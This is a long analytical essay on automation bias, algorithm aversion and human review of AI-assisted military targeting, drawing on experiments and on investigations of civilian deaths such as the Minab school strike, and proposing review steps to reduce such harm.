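When software is more accurate, wrong boxes are rarer and analysts are less likely to expect them. If 95 per cent of the boxes are right, an analyst who has just confirmed 19 launchers in a row expects the next one to be a launcher too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Accurate software is still preferable because it produces fewer wrong boxes to catch, but a force cannot assume that reviewers will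 catch the same share of errors after an upgrade.

Relying on a system can also erode people's skills. Krebs argues that crews who rely on a sensor to find threats become worse at judging them by other means, which matters when the sensor fails. An analyst who spends a year confirming boxes drawn by software gets little practice at searching images without them. This loss of skill is plausible, but Krebs does not measure it.

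A chain of approvals can weaken each person's sense of responsibility. The targeting officer may assume that the analyst has checked the object, while the analyst assumes that the officer will catch any mistake. If a second analyst, as good as the careful one above, judges the remaining objects independently, precision rises from 63 to about 97 per cent. If the second analyst trusts the first instead, precision stays at 63 per cent, although the file looks safer because it has two approvals. The experiments described here tested one person with one adviser at a time, so they do not show how much a chain of approvals weakens responsibility in a targeting cell.

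Organisations can also build deference into their procedures. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them to both human and machine failures, made more likely by the usual practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A crew that follows such a practice is obeying instructions, which a warning about automation bias won't change. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose cases include Army and Navy air-defence incidents, likewise treats the problem as one of organisation and design as well as training.

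### Misreading aerial pictures without AI

People misread aerial images long before software marked objects in them. Krebs examines an Israeli strike on 16 July 2014. Intelligence indicated that Hamas operatives would gather at a compound in Gaza harbour, where Israeli forces had hit a container the day before. The forces sent armed drones to watch the compound. At about four in the afternoon, the drone operators saw several figures run into it towards the container. They classed the figures as Hamas operatives, and the forces fired a missile that killed one of them. The others fled, and a second missile hit them on the public beach.

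The figures were children of the Bakr family. The missiles killed four boys, three aged 10 and one aged 11, and injured four other children.

The Israeli attorney general's office later accepted that photographs taken from the ground made it easy to see that these were children. The state argued that its forces could not have seen this from the air, but it also said they had used the drone to make sure no civilians were present. Krebs points out that the state never explained why they relied on a camera that could not distinguish a child from an adult. One naval intelligence officer said that children and men run differently and that he "had a feeling we hit adults".

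The drone footage should have been an independent check on the intelligence. The operators expected to see Hamas operatives, and Krebs thinks they interpreted the running figures to match that expectation. They believed a fence and a guarded gate kept everyone else out, but they did not use the drone to look for either. After the first missile, they said over the radio that they were unsure where the compound ended and were worried about civilians on the beach, but apparently nobody answered.

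In another of Krebs's cases, from January 2009, Israeli soldiers had told about 100 members of the Al-Samouni family to gather in one house in Gaza. The next morning, some of the men went outside for firewood. Officers looking at a grainy drone picture mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades, and the shelling that followed killed 21 people. The war room also had information from the ground troops about the order to gather there, but the officers seem to have given more weight to the picture.

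Krebs chose cases in which aerial pictures contributed to a disaster, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. She also infers most of the biases from investigation records, knowing the outcome. Still, the 2014 case shows how a check can fail even when it uses a separate source. A yellow box could create the same expectation as the intelligence report, and it would appear on the picture that the analyst is supposed to check.

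### Rejecting correct suggestions

People also make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. They trust their own judgement over a machine's advice when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

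The largest experiment with military personnel found aversion to the algorithm, not automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's output reduced the aversion. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. He objects that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

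That correction is fair, and it counts against any claim that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But officers who are reluctant to approve suggestions may be no better at spotting the wrong ones. If an officer rejected half of the 1,089 boxes at random, the force would strike about 500 fewer wrong objects, sparing the people in them. It would also miss 45 launchers, and 92 per cent of the remaining targets would still be wrong. The quality of the review depends on whether officers reject a larger share of wrong suggestions than of right ones, and a lower approval rate does not show that they do.

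The two sets of findings may also concern different decisions. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people trust a machine when it seems suited to the task. Machines seem suited to sorting images but not to giving ethical advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with military cadets, participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. People are not always aware of their own deference, so such statements are weak evidence about behaviour.

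If this explanation is right, an analyst may accept the label "launcher" too easily while the commander hesitates over the strike. The commander is worried about the family in the farmhouse, not about whether the truck is a crane, so this hesitation would not necessarily lead anyone to correct the label.

Experience appears to affect both errors. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them selective. Among people who had done badly when practising, the share of AI-prompted changes that improved the answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased.

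It is less clear whether cadets reject correct advice as often as civilians do. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that military education reduced only the other error, accepting wrong advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But their 516 trials for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). The count therefore probably includes cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed, which is not a rejection. The true rejection rate may be much lower, and it may differ between cadets and civilians.

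### From volunteers to targeting staff

Horowitz and Kahn originally argued that the public could stand in for military personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The West Point results make that harder to believe. Percentages from civilians, especially those from Holbrook's memory task, probably overstate how often a trained analyst with time and a second sensor would accept a wrong suggestion.

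The cadets are not a close match for targeting staff either. They were about 22 years old and took part for a small amount of course credit, and no lives depended on their answers. The researchers surveyed the cadets in 2025 and the civilians, who came from nine countries, in 2022, so West Point's training may not explain the whole difference between the groups. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook things that the AI fails to flag, which may be the more dangerous error for civilians near a target.

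Legal responsibility, colleagues who ask questions and the chance to request another image would make staff more careful than volunteers. Other conditions of real work would make them less careful. A volunteer judges ten or twelve pictures, while an analyst may confirm boxes for months, on night shifts, with software that is usually right. None of these experiments lasted long enough to reproduce those conditions.

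As a rough illustration, suppose that analysts in the launcher example pass 95 per cent of the real launchers and 8.3 per cent of the false ones, the rate at which cadets switched to wrong answers. Precision after review is then about 51 per cent. This is a best case, because the 8.3 per cent figure leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI. If analysts instead err as often as Dratsch's most experienced radiologists did after a wrong suggestion, they pass 54.5 per cent of the false launchers, and precision is about 14 per cent. No public evidence shows where Maven's analysts fall between these two error rates.

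## What investigations of AI-assisted strikes have found

Investigations of real strikes can show how well a review works when a headquarters is preparing for war, which experiments with volunteers cannot. Armed forces publish few of these investigations, so most public knowledge comes from journalists, officials who talk to them anonymously, and groups that count the dead. The best-documented case is the strike on the school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and even in that case the Pentagon has not released its findings.

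### The strike on the school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a top American target.

Satellite pictures show much of the site's history. The school building and the base belonged to one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence ran between them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The fullest account of the strike, a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that the separating walls and entrances were finished by 2017. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted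 walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still places the school within the same walled compound as the base, so a database entry for the whole compound could easily have covered both.

The time of the strike is less certain. The provincial governor put it at 10.45, an hour after the first air strikes on Iran, according to Amnesty International (2026). Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian deaths in war, cites a teacher who survived and put it at about 11.16, and an Iranian newspaper that put it at 11.20. Staff had already begun phoning parents to collect their children, but many parents said they had half an hour's notice or less.

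Bloomberg identified the weapons as two Tomahawk cruise missiles, though some reports, including one from Iran's education ministry, mention three strikes. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that these were accurate guided weapons and had not strayed off course. The mistake was therefore in the choice of target. The teacher said that the second missile hit less than a minute after the first, which left no time to look at the damage and call off the second. A Tomahawk's crew also fires from far away and does not watch the building as a drone crew would, so the last practical check probably came before launch.

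Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to about 180. Airwars names 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and includes only those it could match to independent sources. In April, the county prosecutor announced 156 deaths, including a six-month-old fetus, and withdrew an earlier figure of 168. Some outlets treated 168 as the total, while others treated it as the number of children and added 14 teachers to get 182, which may be why some American reports give a figure of about 180. The figures of 156 and 157 are more reliable, since both rest on lists of names and the Iranian authorities had no obvious reason to reduce their own count.

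The United States has not accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a second Bloomberg report. On 14 July President Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September the Pentagon said only that it was still investigating. That same month, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

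### Missed chances to correct the record

The Pentagon's full inquiry began in March. Lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has kept it since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Cooper said at a hearing on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). On 13 July, lawmakers wrote to demand the complete, unredacted report (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

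Officials involved in the inquiry described its findings to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. Nobody outside the Pentagon can check their account against the report, and such officials may prefer to blame another office, a political order or software. Commercial satellite pictures support the earliest part of their account, and CNN's sources support some of the rest. According to these accounts, people had at least five chances to prevent the strike.

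The earliest opportunity to catch the error came when the walls went up. The main American database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a routine comparison of the entry with a new image could have distinguished the school from the base. Change detection, which the Air Force was buying in 2018, is meant for this kind of comparison. A new wall gives an analyst good reason to look more closely, although it does not prove that a building has become a school.

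In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system with no connection to the main database, so the entry stayed as it was. The analyst had taken the kind of care that the official rules ask for, but the people who later built the strike list apparently never saw the note. A link between the two systems might have saved the school, as might a rule requiring analysts to send such notes to whoever owned the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the databases, did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them, according to The Decoder.

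CNN reported in July that a further warning reached senior commanders. According to Straight Arrow News' summary, the targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review, and three sources said that commanders approved some of those strikes anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If CNN's sources are right, a commander could have stopped the strike by holding back every flagged site until someone had checked it. How hard that would have been depends on how many records were flagged, which is not public. Warnings stand out when they are rare, for example on 20 records out of 1,000,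 but staff soon learn to click past them if they appear on 800.

The easiest remaining check was to look at a recent picture. The New York Times reported in June that the planners had worked from a seven-year-old satellite picture in which no school was visible, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence, because a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, by which time the walls had stood for two years and the playground was visible from space. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or too coarse to show painted markings, or perhaps it did show a school and nobody recognised it. A newer picture would solve the first problem, but to avoid the last, the reviewer would have needed to ask what else the building might be.

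The last chance to spot the school came in the final days of February, while Central Command was completing its target list. According to the officials, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time for this work. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but much of the work now took several minutes in Maven. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so postponing a strike on a naval headquarters would have been a real military disadvantage. But a building cannot be moved as a launcher can, and an analyst needs only minutes to compare an old picture with a new one. Specialists in civilian harm did not review the site either, partly because the Pentagon had cut their number, and it is unclear whether they would have spotted the school.

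Such a strike has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If they all start from the same database entry, each of them can do their job properly and still pass on a mistake in it.

### Whether Maven recommended the school

The officials told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and eventually became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Their wording doesn't make clear whether Maven ranked the site by itself or planners used Maven to compile a list that they then recommended. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven was generating and prioritising targets during the campaign, but finds no proof that an AI system decided on its own to attack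 a school. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets independently.

As early as March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. It also compares Maven to a food delivery app that suggests what the user probably wants to order. People can be at fault even when software makes the suggestions, because they can give it a false record that puts a school near the top of a list and then approve the list.

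No published account of the Minab strike describes image-recognition software picking out the building. The site was already in American files, so the strike resembles the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when planners also relied on databases that were wrong about a building, more than it resembles a detector mistaking a classroom for a barracks. Outdated records caused deadly mistakes long before Maven existed, but they now seem to get from a database to a strike list faster and with less human attention.

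The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. If their account is right, these staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. The experiments with cadets could not test this form of automation bias, in which people overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it.

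Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may well be right about what it had agreed to supply, but a planner working from a screen is unlikely to have read the contract. Showing the date a person last checked each target's record would have been more useful to the planner than the contract's terms.

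CNN's sources and Bloomberg's describe different failures. In Bloomberg's account, staff expected a warning and took its absence as reassurance, while in CNN's, commanders overrode warnings. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the staff were looking at another, or if commanders knew of the problem and the people below them did not. More automatic alerts would help planners who never received one, but would not prevent a repetition if commanders again decided there was no time to act on them.

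### The vehicle at Barisha

An earlier case came to light only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book on Maven. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men, and both friends were killed and Barakat lost his right arm.

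The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Shabibi does not say what label Maven gave the vehicle or what the commander saw before ordering the attack, so readers cannot tell how much the commander relied on the software.

On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. If Barakat's story is true, the mistake was taking the men inside for a threat. Had Maven missed them too, they would probably have got home. Each extra detection gives the commander another decision to make, and near a raid there may be only seconds to make it. Better recall is usually a selling point, but it can increase the danger to civilians if the software gives no evidence about who is in the vehicles it finds, even when every label is correct.

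### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the first attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven reached a war zone. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version, follows Manson in dating the system's arrival at Baledogle airbase in Somalia to December 2017. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after. Airwars compiles such records from military statements, Somali news reports, social media posts, photographs and videos. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts The Intercept published, and the deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those counts.

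| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had continued to kill 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher average death toll per strike. This higher average may be partly due to chance. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. With numbers this small, such a difference could easily arise even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

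The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, writes that the new rules lowered both the threshold for strikes and the level of command that could approve them. The Intercept also mentions greater use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without AI. They began during the "before" period, which therefore includes strikes under both sets of rules. A better analysis would look only at strikes after the rules changed and compare those that used Maven with those that did not.

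Nobody outside the military can make that comparison, and perhaps nobody inside it can either. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI, in reply to an inquiry for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Maven was present in Somalia, but special operators disconnected the software after its first trial, so some of the 153 strikes in the later period may have involved no AI.

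A change in who recorded the strikes partway through the later period could affect how many deaths are in the database. Airwars got much of its information about strikes before 2019 from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to its page *US Forces in Somalia*. An archived 2025 version of the page gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions in the whole campaign since 2007, while the new analysis gives at least 104 in just four years. Presumably the new analysis includes strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement, or Airwars has since revised its records.

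The military's own figures are far lower. US Africa Command has acknowledged only four civilian deaths, two in April 2018 and two in February 2019, according to The War Horse. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that in the first half of 2019 the command tracked seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. These allegations don't prove that more than four civilians died, but a count of four seems too low for judging whether Maven made strikes safer.

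The Intercept admits that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Its analysis found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, which weakens the claim that Maven visibly reduced it. The analysis does not show that Maven caused the rise or failed to reduce harm, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without it. Manson's reporting gives better grounds for concern about the early software, whose accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30 per cent and sometimes below 10. The Intercept does not apply those figures to Somalia, however, because the training footage came from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

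### The Gospel and Lavender

The most widely quoted figures on careless review come from a disputed 2024 +972 Magazine report on Israel's war in Gaza. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and describes the Gospel as a system that proposes buildings and Lavender as one that proposes people. The Gospel is closer to aerial targeting, but the figures are about Lavender. Lavender worked mainly from data about people, such as their phones and contacts, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a network recognises a launcher in a picture.

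According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had suggested early in the war and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army then allowed wide use of the list, and officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The remaining 10 per cent reportedly included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name.

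According to the report, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people at one point. If a tenth of those were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Forty officers could have spent five minutes on each name and finished in about two working weeks. A shortage of time alone is therefore a poor explanation for such brief reviews, unless the names arrived in sudden bursts or the army had very few qualified reviewers.

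The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This reply is partly compatible with the officers' claims, because a database that combines sources can still produce a ranked list, and a directive does not show how long officers actually spent on each target. But the six officers may not be typical, and the army has not published the sample behind the 90 per cent figure. The officers' account also fits poorly with the experiment in which Israeli personnel were reluctant to follow software, although the participants were not working through thousands of names in the first weeks of a war.

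The army has been more open about the Gospel. It said in 2023 that the system produces recommendations for an analyst, and that the aim is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. That aim is risky because the match rate rises if the software gets better or if analysts stop disagreeing with it, and the rate alone doesn't show which has happened. No public error rate exists for the Gospel.

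### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

People also kill civilians by mistake without AI, as in the strikes on the Kabul aid worker and the Chinese embassy, so a fair test would compare AI-assisted strikes with ordinary ones. Supporters argue that software can search more images than people can, does not get tired, and leaves staff more time for difficult cases. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

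Little public evidence supports this when the software's job is to find targets. In the only published comparison, which is more than two years old, analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven did. Air Force Times attributes those figures to Pentagon data. The Pentagon also has not shown that staff use the time they save to check targets. Before the attack on Iran, they seem to have used it to prepare more targets faster.

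The argument for using software is much stronger when it looks for reasons not to strike, and the Minab strike is the best example. The walls and the playground were visible in commercial satellite pictures, and an analyst had written a note about the changes. A program that compared the target list with either might have flagged the site. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its rules for refreshing old targets.

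Such a check could take little time. For example, if a list of 1,000 sites included ten civilian ones, and the software flagged eight of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, analysts would have about 58 sites to recheck. At an hour each, that is a day's work for seven or eight people. Even if half of the flagged sites were hard to resolve, postponing 29 strikes out of 1,000 would hardly change the first day of a war.

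There is still little evidence that the new tools work. One person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but gave no number, and nobody has published how many errors they missed. Maven also cannot correct the military's main databases, so a mistake it catches for one strike could reappear in the next list unless a person changes the entry. This still worries some defence officials and outside experts.

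The two civilian sites that the software missed in the example would be in more danger than before if analysts assumed that unflagged sites had been cleared. Staff at Central Command reportedly made that assumption before Minab, when Maven had no flagging function, and they have more reason to make it now that it does.

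## What a careful review consists of

Staff at Central Command reportedly assumed that an unflagged record was sound, and they may not have thought they were being careless. "Appropriate" care is harder to misunderstand if it is defined as specific actions that a person either takes or doesn't.

No public US document lists such actions for targets that software has found in images. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, take the usual view that Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets, so it has no steps for reviewing the recommendations. Most of the actions can be found in other sources. Some come from the law of war and targeting doctrine. Others come from *Responsible by Design* (2025) by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023, and from *AI for Military Decision-Making* by CSET, a research centre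 at Georgetown University.

The table lists eight steps in a workable order. Its right-hand column shows what goes beyond the published texts.

| Step | Published basis | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the image before the label | GC REAIM: policies that put human judgement first | The order |
| Check the age of the image and the database entry | US Law of War Manual: review the reliability of the information | Checking each date separately |
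| Find a source that does not depend on the same data | US vetting: compare the identification with other intelligence | The test of independence |
| Check the no-strike list and recent changes at the site | NATO targeting doctrine, for the list | The search for changes |
| Look for signs of civilian use | Article 57 and the manual's presumption of protection | Looking at several times of day |
| State what would prove the identification wrong | GC REAIM: evidence that lets operators contest an output | Writing it down before searching |
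| Record the reason | GC REAIM: audit trails | A sentence on the evidence |
| Reject or delay without penalty | Article 57: cancel or suspend the attack | Protection from penalty |

### Looking before reading the label

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020, in which software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, studying images in their command post, confirmed the choice, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers could have refused, but they had to decide whether the object was a tank after the software had picked it out.

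A more careful system would first show the picture without a box or a label. The analyst would write down what is in it and how certain they are before uncovering the label. No published rule requires this order, but the research on anchoring supports it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, raises the concern that commanders may also anchor on the software's casualty estimate, even when newer information supports a different one. A commander could likewise write down their own estimate of civilian harm before seeing the software's.

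If every picture in the queue contains a detection, a picture's presence there hints to analysts that it shows a target. Adding some pictures in which the software found nothing would weaken that hint. It would also keep analysts in practice at searching unaided, and they might spot objects the software missed.

People who answer before seeing the software's advice can still defer to it afterwards, as many participants did in the drone and aircraft experiments. A written first answer is useful mainly because it shows where the analyst and the software disagreed. The West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong. At that rate, an analyst would wrongly accept about 83 of the 999 false boxes in the launcher example. A second analyst could review these changed answers in about three hours, at two minutes each.

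### Old pictures and dependent sources

The analyst checks at least three dates: when the sensor took the picture, when a person last reviewed the database entry, and when somebody copied the target list that the staff are using. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the last date matters because staff have done most of the coordination behind the daily list of air targets in Excel and PowerPoint, and security rules or poor communications often force them to edit separate copies. If staff move a site from the target list to the no-strike list because of new information, a planner with an old copy still sees it listed as a target. A single shared system would largely solve this problem.

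If a picture is old, the reviewer has reason to get a new one. The acceptable age depends on what could have changed since it was taken, so a picture from last week may do for a bridge but is useless for a launcher that can drive away in minutes.

The analyst then needs a source that would not repeat an error in the image label. A language model's summary of Maven's detections would repeat it, and so would a report whose writer copied the site's description from the same database. A radio intercept or a soldier who can see the truck is usually an independent check.

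A search that finds nothing is also evidence. In the earlier example, a careful analyst's review left 86 launchers and 50 other objects, so 63 per cent of the remaining boxes were right. Suppose a search of radio traffic would find something for 60 per cent of the launchers and 3 per cent of the other objects. If it finds nothing for a particular truck, the chance that the truck is a launcher falls to about 41 per cent. If the analyst recorded the result as "no further information", the commander would not see that drop.

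Gathering all this used to take up most of an analyst's time. Drew Cukor, quoted by CSIS, recalled that people spent roughly 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Putting the sources on one screen makes an independent check much easier, which is one of the better arguments for Maven. However, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may do less checking of their own if they think the system "already cross-checks everything". Dorsey describes a worse outcome, in which software produces such long target lists that people under time pressure skip verification altogether.

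An analyst who has the current no-strike list can check it quickly. A match should stop the process until someone has resolved it. The absence of a match proves little, so the analyst should also compare the newest picture with older ones. A new wall, gate or car park may mean that the use of a site has changed, even if nobody has updated its entry.

### Evidence against the attack

Signs of civilian life are easy to miss because they come and go. A picture taken at three in the morning will not show a school's pupils. Near a suspected launcher, an analyst might look for washing outside a farmhouse, a tended vegetable plot, or a car that leaves every morning and returns at night. This requires pictures from several times of day, which someone has to request.

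GC REAIM recommends procedures for AI systems to alert their operators to unexpected threats to the lives of protected people. Such alerts would help when the software can detect the people, but it cannot alert anyone to a family indoors. The analyst should therefore report how hard anyone has looked for civilians, as well as how many they found.

This matters especially where a force uses a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which Dorsey explains is a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may authorise a strike without higher approval. If the estimate for the farmhouse is zero only because no camera has seen its occupants, the case may never reach the senior commander who would have asked about them. The cutoff can be a convenient way to decide who reviews a strike, but it is not a test of whether the expected harm is excessive.

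Before searching further, the analyst should write down what would prove the identification wrong. For the truck, it might be a hook and cable, a building company's name on the door, or an earlier picture of the same vehicle lifting steel. This guards against confirmation bias, because an analyst who has already named the cable as a reason to reject the label will find it harder to explain the cable away. GC REAIM describes a related design technique that uses "defeaters", which are system warnings or outside evidence that let an operator question or override the system's output.

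The analyst's record can be short. An adequate entry might list four tubes visible in an infrared image, a rocket unit's radio detected nearby half an hour earlier, and no lifting gear in the last ten pictures. Ticking a box marked "verified" would be quicker, but the commander would not learn from it what the analyst had seen. GC REAIM wants audit trails to include the points at which people intervened and the model's configuration and outputs, so that investigators can later reconstruct what was on the screen.

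Finally, the analyst needs to be able to accept a target, reject it or report that there is not enough evidence. If the system offers only the first two options, analysts who are unsure have to answer as if they were sure. An expired timer should never count as approval. The duty under Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack can give a refusal legal backing, and GC REAIM encourages secure channels through which operators can report misuse or malfunctions. Neither guarantees a fair performance appraisal for an analyst who delays a target that others want to strike. A unit that praises analysts for the number of targets they clear per shift penalises those who take longer, even if its written policy allows delay.

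### Three targets, three amounts of care

CSET recommends that commanders decide, based on the risk, when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a decision-support system. Commanders can also base the length of a review on the risk. The minimums in this table illustrate what a commander might require, but no published rule contains them.

| | Launcher alone in a desert | Building in a town | Moving vehicle near troops under fire |
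|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes to hours | Usually days | Seconds to minutes |
| Likely victims of a mistake | The people in the vehicle | Occupants and neighbours | The people in the vehicle and passers-by |
| Minimum evidence | A clear image and an independent source | Recent images from several times of day, an independent source on who uses the building, and a search for civilian use | Evidence that links this vehicle to the attack |
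| Minimum review | One analyst and one officer | Two analysts working separately, a specialist in civilian harm and a lawyer | The person watching the video and a commander in contact with the troops |

The launcher in the desert needs the lightest planned review because few people live nearby and the object is military by design. Staff still need to look at it properly, because Maven's image recognition has reportedly done badly in deserts and a water tanker would be alone there too. If the vehicle drives into a village while staff are preparing the strike, they have to assess the danger to civilians again.

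A building in a town warrants every step of the review because it has many possible uses, its appearance may not show which one is current, and a mistake would also affect the people next door. The building will stay where it is, so a day's delay usually matters little.

A moving vehicle is the hardest case because time is shortest and the evidence is often poor. Nobody can wait for a satellite, and the date of a database entry hardly matters when the commander is watching live video. The commander still needs a reason to think this vehicle is taking part in the attack. The troops can provide one, but an officer should ask them to describe the vehicle and its direction before telling them what is on the screen, because they may agree too readily if they first hear that a white pickup is approaching from the north. The officer can write down the reason afterwards, but someone has to keep watching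 the vehicle until the weapon hits.

### When delay costs lives

Careful review has an obvious cost. A launcher may fire on a town while an analyst waits for another picture, and soldiers may die while a commander tries to identify a pickup. Wolf's test for a feasible precaution, which weighs the benefit to civilians against the military disadvantage, suggests when another look is worth the wait:

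(1 − P) × d × H > P × m × V.

P is the probability that the identification is right, and d is the share of mistakes that another look would catch. H is the harm a mistaken strike would do, m is the chance of losing a real target during the wait, and V is the harm from losing it, including the lives the target might then take.

Suppose the identification is 90 per cent likely to be right, another look would catch half of the mistakes, and H equals V. The look is worthwhile if m, the chance of losing a real target, is below about 5.6 per cent. If a mistake would do four times as much harm, the limit rises to about 22 per cent. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, m is close to zero, so even a modest chance of catching a mistake justifies waiting. If it is a launcher raising its tubes towards a town, V may be so large that only a few more seconds of review are justified.

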